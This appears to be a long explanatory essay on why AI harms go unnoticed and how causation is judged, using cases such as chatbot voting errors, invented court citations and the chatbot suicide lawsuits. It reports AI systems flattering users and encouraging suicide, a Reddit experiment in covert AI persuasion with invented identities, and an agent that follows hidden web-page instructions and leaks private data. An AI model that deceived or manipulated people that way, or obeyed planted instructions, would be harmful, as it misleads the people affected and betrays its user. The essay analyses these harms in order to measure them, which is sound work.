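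The Army's near-miss database held 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near the airport, and the battalion that flew the route had no hazard reports about it on file. Pilots may have underreported, but they may also have been unaware of some encounters. If a helicopter without TCAS triggers an alert in an airliner, the helicopter's crew may never find out.

The Army also had no programme to check its helicopters' flight data for safety problems. Defense Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it. After the crash, analysts examined 13 months of radar data from the stretch of the route where the aircraft collided. Of 523 flights there by Army and other helicopters, 260 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

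### Why detection didn't prevent the crash

The controllers in the tower already knew about the danger. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and controllers formed a working group that proposed moving or removing that part of the route. A helicopter flying over the riverbank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner approaching Runway 33. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on pilots' charts. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for ground traffic, and it left the route where it was.

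Few of the organisations involved could see all the data. The FAA's air traffic division had access to ARIA, PDARS and most of the reports. PSA Airlines, which operated Flight 5342 for American, took part in a national data-sharing programme but couldn't see the ARIA or PDARS encounters. The Army didn't take part in the programme or ask the FAA for data. Nobody routinely told helicopter operators when one of their aircraft had triggered an alert in an airliner. One operator that did learn of such an alert changed its procedures.

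The FAA had the data, but it mostly reviewed encounters one at a time. Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA sent its reviewers 874 encounters from the area around the airport. They classified none as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. According to the NTSB, the reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. Under visual separation, a helicopter could pass very close to an airliner without breaking a rule, so a reviewer could close every case correctly and miss that similar encounters kept happening in the same place.

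When the FAA did combine its data for national comparisons, it put all the traffic at each airport together, so the helicopter encounters disappeared into the total and Washington didn't stand out. After the crash, analysts mapped only the encounters between helicopters and airplanes, and the collision site was among the places where these encounters clustered. The FAA could have drawn that map earlier, since PDARS already held the data.

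Some events also went unreported because people feared retaliation. A former safety specialist at the tower told investigators that controllers often did not report losses of separation, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". She described retaliation after she raised concerns, and spoke to investigators only after she retired. Other controllers said they were comfortable using ATSAP, and they had filed about 40 reports a year through it. Both accounts could be true, because ATSAP protects the person who reports, while a mandatory report can embarrass the tower's managers.

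Better reporting would have strengthened the case for moving the route but might not have changed the outcome. The FAA already had records of more than 15,000 encounters in which an airliner and a helicopter came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and its own controllers had warned it where the danger was. The FAA removed the section of the route near the airport in March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

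The FAA has had similar trouble with runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The transportation department's inspector general found that the agency "lacks an integrated approach" to analysing them, according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*. For encounters in the air, the NTSB has asked the FAA to adopt one objective definition of "too close" and publish a database of every case that meets it. Analysts could then compare airports and years on the same basis.

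## Which AI harms go unnoticed, and why?

Radar recorded the close calls near Washington whether or not the pilots noticed them. Most AI harms have no equivalent of radar, so they are recorded only if a person notices something wrong and suspects AI. The chance of that depends heavily on the kind of harm. The last column below is a judgement based on how these harms work, because nobody has measured how many are missed at each step.

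| Kind of harm | What the victim sees | Who else could notice | Where most cases drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | A plausible answer or document | Anyone who checks it against a reliable source | Detection |
| Covert manipulation | An argument from an apparent human | Other users, the platform, the AI company | Detection |
| Criminal misuse | A fraud or a cyberattack | Police, banks, the AI company | Attribution |
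| Diffuse discrimination | One rejection | Whoever holds the data on many decisions | Detection |
| Slow harm, such as dependence | A habit or a friendship | Family, teachers, the AI company | Detection, because there is no single event to notice |

### Wrong answers about voting

A voter asks a chatbot which identification to bring to the polling station, and the chatbot gives the rules from the previous election. If a poll worker turns the voter away, the voter may blame the election office or their own memory. The poll worker sees someone without the right document and has no reason to ask where the advice came from. The chatbot's developer may have a record of the conversation but doesn't know what happened at the polling station.

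In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) measured how common such answers are by testing six AI models in June 2026. They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and compared the replies with answers they compiled from official sources. Of the 900 English replies, 6% were outdated and another 6% were wrong in some other way. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or otherwise wrong. Two replies from Meta's model gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

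If 12% of answers are wrong or outdated and the errors are independent, a voter who asks five questions has a 47% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.88⁵). The error rate may be lower nationally, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public apps have.

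On the other hand, the 12% figure leaves out some harmful answers. Another 16% of the English replies were correct at their core but incomplete or unclear, and the researchers don't count these as ones that could meaningfully mislead someone. Yet by their own definition, a voter who followed an incomplete answer could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away.

The models did much better when the researchers asked leading questions based on false claims about election fraud. All six usually rejected the claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. A journalist looking for a chatbot that spreads conspiracy theories would have found few examples, while less newsworthy errors about documents and deadlines were much more common.

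Other tests give different error rates because they use different questions and scoring. In a test by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). But all such tests count only wrong answers, and estimating lost votes would also require knowing how many voters asked, how many acted on the answer without checking it, and how many of those would otherwise have voted.

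### Medical notes and court filings

Many doctors use AI software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the doctor is supposed to correct before signing. Suppose the draft leaves out an allergy and the tired doctor doesn't notice. The patient leaves with no sign that anything is wrong. Another doctor may rely on the note a year later, and by then the best proof of the error is the audio recording, if the clinic kept it.

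Courts catch invented citations much more reliably than other AI errors. In 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Avianca's lawyers looked for the decisions, couldn't find them and told the judge, who fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000. Lawyers in many other cases have since made the same mistake.

An invented citation in a court filing gets caught because the filing goes to an opponent who gains from finding a fault in it. The opponent can check in minutes whether the cited decision exists. If it doesn't, AI is the obvious explanation, since lawyers rarely make up cases themselves. The filing and the judge's response usually become public too, so the error meets nearly every condition for being recorded in a database of AI harms.

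This check has gaps even in law. An opponent without a lawyer may not look up the citations. If the AI cites a real decision but misstates the ruling, someone has to read the decision to notice. A contract or will may go unchallenged for years, or forever. A database of AI errors could therefore contain many invented citations and hardly any faulty medical notes, even if the faulty notes were more common and did more damage.

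### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Silent errors are usually accidents, but in covert manipulation someone deliberately hides the AI from the people it is meant to influence. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it, then award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

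From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used 34 accounts to post comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. For some of the posts, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Other models wrote 16 possible replies, and a further model chose the best in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes.

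Many of the comments relied on invented personal backgrounds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one written as if by a survivor of statutory rape and another as if by a worker at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments in a public archive and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience of this kind.

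The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. The researchers reported that between 9% and 18% of the AI's comments earned a delta, depending on the method, compared with 3% for human users. They left out 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on because those posts had disappeared from the forum. If posters who changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts, the true success rate could be quite different.

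Over those four months, according to the researchers, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit didn't know about the experiment either. Its automatic spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments from other users, as Administrata noted in a repost of 404 Media's first story, but that didn't lead anyone to the experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle have noticed the requests sent to their models. Meta's Llama, which the researchers also used, can run on anyone's computers, where Meta can't see the requests.

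The experiment became known because the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-written comments but said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. An advertiser or a government using the same software would have had no reason to write to the moderators.

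People disagreed about the harm even after the facts were public. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The AI Incident Database files the moderators' announcement, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), under a single incident, so the 1,783 deceptive comments count once in its total.

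### Fraud and other misuse

Victims of crimes committed with AI often notice the crime but not the use of AI. A company that pays a fake invoice finds out when the real supplier asks for its money. The email that came with the invoice may look much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The fraudster knows but has reason to keep quiet, so the case goes on record as ordinary fraud. Even if police find the chatbot conversations on the fraudster's laptop, they can't easily tell whether the fraud would have worked without AI.

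Failed fraud attempts, the equivalent of near misses in aviation, rarely leave a record. Someone who hangs up on a caller with a cloned voice has lost nothing and may take it for a wrong number. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 of these calls in one year and 1% succeed. The next year they make 40,000, but people are warier and only 0.25% succeed. Both years have 100 victims, so the police figures stay flat while the number of attempts quadruples. If people then relax and the success rate returns to 1%, there will be 400 victims, an increase that no one could have predicted from the earlier police figures.

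Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether three kinds of deliberate harm were getting worse relative to exposure. Their method assumes that AI use leaves some public trace, but attackers don't disclose theirs. They couldn't reach a verdict on cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They reached one for voice-clone fraud only by counting a broad population as exposed instead of the people fraudsters had targeted, and they consider that a weak denominator.

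### One rejection at a time

Suppose a lender's AI system approves 60% of applicants from one group but only 50% of equally qualified applicants from another. Out of 1,000 applicants in the second group, it rejects 500. If it had approved both groups at 60%, it would have rejected only 400. The other 100 lost a loan to discrimination, but they can't tell, because their rejection letters look like everyone else's.

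The gap between the groups appears only when someone compares many decisions. With 200 applicants from each group, a gap of 10 percentage points is about twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and many statisticians would start to take it seriously. A gap of 2 points would take nearly 5,000 applicants from each group to stand out as clearly, so a group of friends comparing their letters could not detect it.

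The lender has enough decisions to check for racial discrimination but may not know applicants' race. US mortgage lenders must report each applicant's race and the outcome of the application to the government, so outsiders can look for racial gaps in the outcomes. For most other consumer loans, US law generally forbids lenders to ask about race. The rule is meant to prevent discrimination, but it also makes discrimination by an algorithm harder to find.

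Some cases reach the record through lawsuits or academic surveys, and Mengesha and colleagues rate the chance of this as moderate. But people have to suspect harm before they sue, and a rejection letter gives them little reason to suspect it.

### Dependence and other slow harms

A teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot may see it as a friend, while their parents see a child who spends a lot of time on the phone. There may be no single event that they could report.

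Addiction and desensitisation are rarely recorded among the 1,331 child-related cases in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Each case had to be a discrete event or episode that had become public, and 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor. The main harm to the child was sexualisation, which includes fake nude images, in 316 cases and addiction or compulsive use in 79 (6%). The researchers put no cases in their category for desensitisation. They warn that these numbers reflect what gets reported and don't show that sexualisation outweighs dependence.

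Slow harms can enter the record when they end in a sudden one. In one case, a 14-year-old boy formed a close relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers recorded the harm as loss of life. They recorded the relationship only as the failure behind it, a design that encourages people to rely too much on a chatbot or see it as human. If the boy had lived but lost sleep and dropped his friends, there might have been no case to record.

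Automatic checks on individual replies can also miss dependence, because it can develop without any single message breaking a rule. The company could look at patterns over weeks, such as how many hours a user talks to the AI each night. But long hours aren't harmful in themselves, and some users may benefit from the companionship. Someone would have to choose a limit, much as an airline chooses the descent rate that counts as an event, and people agree far less about how much conversation is too much than about how fast a descent is too fast.

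### Do serious harms surface anyway?

Some AI harms are easy to notice. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates and shared them in messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, but other people at the school saw the images. The study of child-related incidents includes both cases. Each involved something that people other than the AI's user could see, and AI's part in it was fairly clear. A harm doesn't have to be severe to get noticed, since the student near Baltimore suffered no physical injury.

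An optimist could still argue that any harm serious enough to matter will eventually become public. Deaths and large financial losses leave records, and a common harm has many chances to come out. If each case independently has a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that 1,000 cases all stay hidden is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots became public, and their families' lawsuits revealed details of the conversations.

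Even on these assumptions, if each case has a 1% chance of surfacing, the first to surface will on average be the hundredth. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because cases of the same kind often go unnoticed for the same reason. If nobody suspects that a lender's system discriminates, the thousandth rejection is no more likely to raise suspicion than the first. The Reddit experiment came close to testing independence directly. If each of its 1,783 comments had had an independent 1% chance of prompting a user to publicly voice suspicion of AI, at least one such complaint would almost certainly have appeared, but the researchers saw none.

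A severe outcome can also be recorded without any sign that AI contributed to it. A suicide always leads to a death certificate, but the certificate won't mention a chatbot if nobody knew about the person's conversations with it. A relative has to find the conversations, perhaps on a locked phone, and think them important enough to tell someone. In the cases that became lawsuits, a family did all of this and then found a lawyer.

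The optimist's argument also leaves out harms that are small for each person but large in total. Suppose a chatbot gives 50,000 people in one state the wrong voter registration deadline, and 1% of them miss the real one as a result. Those 500 lost votes could decide a close local election, but each of those people would know only that they had registered too late.

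## How can anyone tell whether AI caused a harm?

When a family finds months of chatbot conversations on the phone of someone who died by suicide, they learn that the person used AI. They don't yet know whether it played any part in the death. "AI caused this harm" can mean three different things, which need different evidence. In the painkiller case, they would be:

- AI was involved. The person asked a chatbot about the dose.
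- AI contributed. The person took too much because of the chatbot's answer.
- The harm would not have happened without AI. With no chatbot to ask, the person would have read the leaflet in the box and taken a safe dose.

The chat log can prove that the person asked about the dose. To show that the answer contributed to the harm, investigators also have to find out why the person took that dose. The AI system's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system. No record can settle this directly, because the events without the system never took place.

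Most counts of AI harm require, at most, proof that AI was involved. Under NHTSA's reporting order, a crash can count if the automation was on, regardless of who was to blame. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that the database accepts an alleged harm "where an AI system is implicated". They consider some uncertainty about causes unavoidable because public reports are often incomplete. One classification scheme that researchers apply to the database therefore separates known technical causes from likely ones.

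"Without the AI system" also needs a definition. Suppose 8% of people who ask a chatbot about a dose take too much, compared with 5% of those who use a search engine and 1% of those who ask a pharmacist. If these groups are otherwise alike, the chatbot adds seven percentage points of risk for someone who would have asked a pharmacist and three for someone who would have searched the web. In a negligence case, courts usually ask what would have happened if the company had been more careful, in which case the chatbot might have given the right dose.

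### When two causes would each have been enough

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which the defendant's conduct counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug to someone who would have taken that dose anyway, the chatbot's error fails the test.

The test gives the wrong answer when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose the person finds the same dangerous dose in a chatbot's answer and on a web forum, and would have trusted either one alone. Without the chatbot, the person would still have followed the forum, and without the forum, the chatbot. The test therefore wrongly implies that neither piece of bad advice caused the illness. Law students usually learn this problem through the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house.

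In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a fix, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. He counted something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm. The chatbot's answer, the person's trust in chatbots and the tablets in the cupboard form such a set. The other two would not have made anyone ill without the answer, so the answer counts as a cause. The forum post counts too, by the same reasoning.

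Many families have sued OpenAI in California, where courts ask whether something was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it needn't be the only cause. As part of this test, courts normally require that the harm would not have happened without it (the but-for test), except when two independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm.

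AI agents carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and their failures usually have several necessary causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. The attacker's text and the developer's weak filtering can both pass the but-for test, so the test doesn't single out one culprit.

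To work out what happened, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Public databases usually lack the sensitive material, such as the agent's written reasoning. Investigators can't rerun an air crash or a patient's treatment, but they can rerun an agent's task if they have the original model and its inputs. If an agent leaked data after reading hidden text, for example, they can remove that text and see whether the agent still leaks the data.

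Even a developer with full access to its own model may not find the cause of a harm. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company could say only that several changes "may have played a part" in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

### How drug safety judges a single case

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many use a system from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, known as WHO-UMC, which has four main categories:

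- Certain: the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the patient improved after stopping the drug. The event must also be a recognised and specific kind of drug reaction, and if necessary doctors confirm it by giving the drug again.
- Probable: the timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping.
- Possible: the timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event.
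- Unlikely: the timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible.

Two more categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess.

The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, assigns points based on similar considerations. An unknown answer scores zero. The last column below is a judgement about how well each question applies to chatbots.

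| Question | Yes | No | Use for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Good, once such reports exist |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Good, because logs have times |
| Did the patient improve after stopping it? | +1 | 0 | Good for delusions or dependence, none for deaths |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took it again? | +2 | −1 | Same, but a deliberate test would be unethical |
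| Could other causes alone explain the event? | −1 | +2 | Essential, but often hard to answer |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Poor, since there is no obvious placebo |
| Was there a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | Rough, with harmful replies in the log as the equivalent |
| Did the reaction vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Rough, with hours of use as the dose |
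| Did the patient react to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Good, if the person used other chatbots |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Good |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful".

If a person with a long history of depression receives chatbot replies that encourage suicide and dies soon afterwards, the case scores 3, or "possible". It gets 2 points for the timing, 1 for the harmful replies and 1 for the confirmed death, but loses 1 for the depression. If a man with no history of mental illness becomes delusional while using a chatbot, recovers when he stops and relapses when he starts again, the case scores 9, or "definite". It gets 2 points for the timing, 1 for the recovery, 2 for the relapse, 2 for the lack of other causes, 1 for harmful replies in the log and 1 for a psychiatrist's records.

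The more severe harm gets a weaker rating partly because a person who has died can't stop using the chatbot and recover. A rating of "possible" doesn't mean that AI probably played no part. The thresholds also come from drug reactions, so they can't be used to work out how often a chatbot actually caused the harm in cases rated "probable".

Dose is harder to interpret for a chatbot than for a drug. A tablet contains a fixed amount, but a lonely person may talk to a chatbot for longer because they feel worse. Rising use before a crisis could therefore be a cause of the decline, a symptom of it or both. The WHO-UMC categories and the Naranjo questions are still useful as a checklist, because they require an assessor to look for other explanations before blaming the AI.

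### From a group's risk to a single case

Data on groups can sometimes provide a probability where a single case gives only a verdict such as "possible". Suppose 20 in 100,000 people would suffer some harm over five years without using a chatbot, but 30 in 100,000 do with it. The risk ratio, or RR, is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it, here 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. Ten of the 30 cases are excess cases, meaning that they are above the number expected without the chatbot. The excess as a share of all exposed cases is often called the probability of causation:

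probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

If nothing distinguishes the 30 cases from one another, each has a one-third probability of having been caused by the chatbot. American civil courts generally require a plaintiff to show a probability of causation above 50%. All 30 people would therefore lose if they relied on this figure alone, even though the chatbot added ten cases.

The formula gives more than 50% only if RR is above 2, and some courts have used that as a threshold for evidence from population studies. The threshold can also be too generous, because at an RR of 2.5 the probability is 60% and every plaintiff could win, including some who would have suffered the harm anyway. Britain's compensation scheme for nuclear workers with cancer avoids this all-or-nothing outcome by making partial payments when the probability is between 20% and 50%.

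The calculation works only if the two groups are otherwise comparable. If unhappy people are more likely to confide in chatbots, users could have 1.5 times the risk of non-users even if the chatbots had no effect. Evidence about a particular person can also raise or lower the probability. For example, if a user wrote that a chatbot's reply changed their mind, it would be more plausible that the chatbot influenced them.

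### Why one third may be too low

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected in 1988 that the excess fraction isn't the same as the fraction of cases in which exposure played a causal part. The exposure may still have affected the 20 people who would have suffered the harm anyway. If the harm is death and the chatbot brought eight of those 20 deaths forward by a year, within the same five-year period, it played a part in 18 of the 30 deaths, or 60%, but the risk ratio over the five years is still 1.5. Because everyone dies eventually, courts normally treat bringing a death forward as causing it.

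Benefits can hide harms too. A chatbot might talk some people out of suicide and encourage others to attempt it. If it prevented six of the 20 deaths that would otherwise have happened and caused 16 new ones, there would again be 30 deaths (20 − 6 + 16). The chatbot would have caused 16 of the 30, or 53%, which is enough to pass the courts' threshold, but the formula would still give one third.

Population data can't distinguish these possibilities because they all produce the same totals. So if the groups are comparable, the chatbot played a part in at least one third of the cases. A court that treats that minimum as the actual probability will sometimes reject claims that are more likely than not to be true.

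### Measuring misuse uplift

The same comparison applies to criminals who use AI. Misuse uplift is the increase in a malicious user's chance of success that is due to AI:

uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success without AI

If AI raises the chance of success from 2% to 5%, the uplift is three percentage points. The risk ratio is then 2.5, so at least 60% of the attempts that succeeded with AI would have failed without it.

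Since researchers can't randomly give AI to criminals, some give it to volunteers who do harmless versions of dangerous tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in mid-2025, half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus.

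In the main result of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This difference, about four people versus five, could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group, which makes it harder for anyone to influence the result.

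With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from minus 9 to plus 6 percentage points, and the upper end would nearly double the internet group's rate. Active Site also noted that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures. If the measures were independent and AI made no difference, the AI group would do better on at least 16 of them in about one trial in 7,000. But the same people produced all 17 results, so the measures aren't independent, and the evidence for a benefit is weaker than that figure suggests.

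Computer-based tests produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions relevant to biological security. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outperformed experts on some of the tests.

Both results can be true, because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out. One of the laboratory trial's researchers wrote for the evaluation group METR (2026) that an OpenAI model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work. The trial found little sign that novices could do so with mid-2025 models, but today's models are much more capable, so the result may already be out of date.

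Neither study can show how much misuse happens. Volunteers have no criminal motive, and a real attacker might have scientific training, more time or accomplices. AI could also lead more people to try. If 100 people attempt a crime with a 1% chance of success, one will succeed on average. If AI doubles that chance and triples the number of attempts, the average rises to six, but a trial would detect only the doubling. A trial's average also can't show whether a particular attack depended on AI.

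### The lawsuits over chatbot suicides

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Other families also sued, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court brought several of the lawsuits together (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order covered twelve cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some concern delusions or other psychological harm to people who are still alive, so 33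 isn't a count of deaths.

The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves. The Raines' complaint, which cites the logs in detail, alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and offered to help him write a suicide note.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT hadn't caused Adam's death. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards and broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer objected that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

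The 1,275 mentions and the 100 appeals to seek help can both be accurate, because they come from the same conversations. A mention of suicide could be a warning or an encouragement, so a count alone is weak evidence of the chatbot's influence. The order of the messages in a complete log is more informative, because it can show who first raised a subject, whether the user had a plan before the chatbot replied, and whether the plan changed afterwards.

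The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, depends partly on where an idea came from. He wrote on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN". His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek term behind it, appeared 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. He believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The shared vocabulary is good evidence that the conversations mattered to Mathias. The case that ChatGPT contributed would be stronger if it introduced the idea, but Mathias might have met it in a book and asked ChatGPT to discuss it.

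Chat logs leave out most of a person's life, such as an argument at school or a conversation with a friend, and the user may have deleted messages or talked to other chatbots. Survivors can fill some of these gaps. Allan Brooks, a Canadian plaintiff, spent about three weeks convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics with ChatGPT's help, until Google's chatbot Gemini told him this was very unlikely. He can explain which replies persuaded him, but the families of people who died can only infer this.

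A death soon after a chatbot conversation is only limited evidence that the chatbot caused it. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another lawsuit, in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. The daughter's conversation the night she died makes a connection plausible, but people also turn to chatbots because they are already in crisis. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so some would die soon after a conversation even if it had no effect on them.

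A judge or jury would also have to decide what the alternative was. Without a chatbot, the person might have called a friend, searched the web or talked to nobody. A more careful chatbot might have ended the conversation or alerted a parent. Rerunning the old model can show how often it gives a harmful reply to the same messages, but not how the person would have reacted to a better reply.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. It is unclear whether courts will treat a chatbot as a product, which strict product liability requires.

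One set of conversations can raise more than one causal question. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. The issue in a state lawsuit is whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and in a federal lawsuit it is whether ChatGPT contributed to his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). In April 2026 a federal judge let the federal case go ahead because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue in it. A jury could find that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's suspicions of his mother without finding that it contributed to his suicide.

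### When databases blame AI without proof

Attribution can also go wrong in the other direction. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that don't exist. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked them properly and couldn't explain how they got into the brief, but she said "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. The court removed the citations and referred her for possible discipline without deciding where they had come from.

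Axis Intelligence's public tracker of AI failures nevertheless listed the case among its 48 incidents and named generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) pointed out that the tracker's own rules exclude judgments that don't establish where false citations came from. The entry also correctly reported the lawyer's denial. One of the tracker's checks uses software to confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the court document, but a genuine quotation doesn't necessarily support the label next to it. It isn't clear whether software or a human editor made the mistake.

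The entry could still be right, because the lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part. She could have copied the citations from a document someone else wrote with AI. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court in March 2026, the other side blamed AI for a brief full of nonexistent cases. *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (Nebraska Public Media, 2026) reports that the court called the brief "potentially AI-generated" and dismissed the appeal. The lawyer who filed it first denied using AI but later admitted it, according to Divorce.law, a legal website that cites a local television station.

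Suppose AI produced 95 of every 100 invented citations, but the lawyers admit it in only 60 of those 95. An editor who lists all 100 will catch every AI case but include five false entries, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 95%. An editor who lists only the admitted cases will include no false entries but miss 35 real ones, which raises the positive predictive value to 100% but lowers the sensitivity to 63%.

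Editors can also include doubtful cases and label them. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a 2025 report by the consulting firm KPMG. GPTZero, which makes software to detect AI writing, said only five of the report's 45 citations accurately matched their sources. The entry describes the AI errors as alleged and notes that nobody has confirmed which system was involved or how much it contributed. An analyst can then count such cases separately and see how much the total depends on them.

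## What do AI incident databases built from news reports show and hide?

People read each submission to the AI Incident Database before it becomes an entry, so they can label doubtful cases. The OECD monitor uses language models for nearly all of this reading. Both databases depend on somebody making a harm public first, but their totals can't be compared directly because they turn articles into entries in such different ways.

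### From article to entry

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues corresponded with contributors and learned that most submit articles they find by chance, while some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find stories in other languages. Editors then decide whether an article describes a new incident or one already in the database.

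In spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a handful of contributors had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most active were current or former editors.

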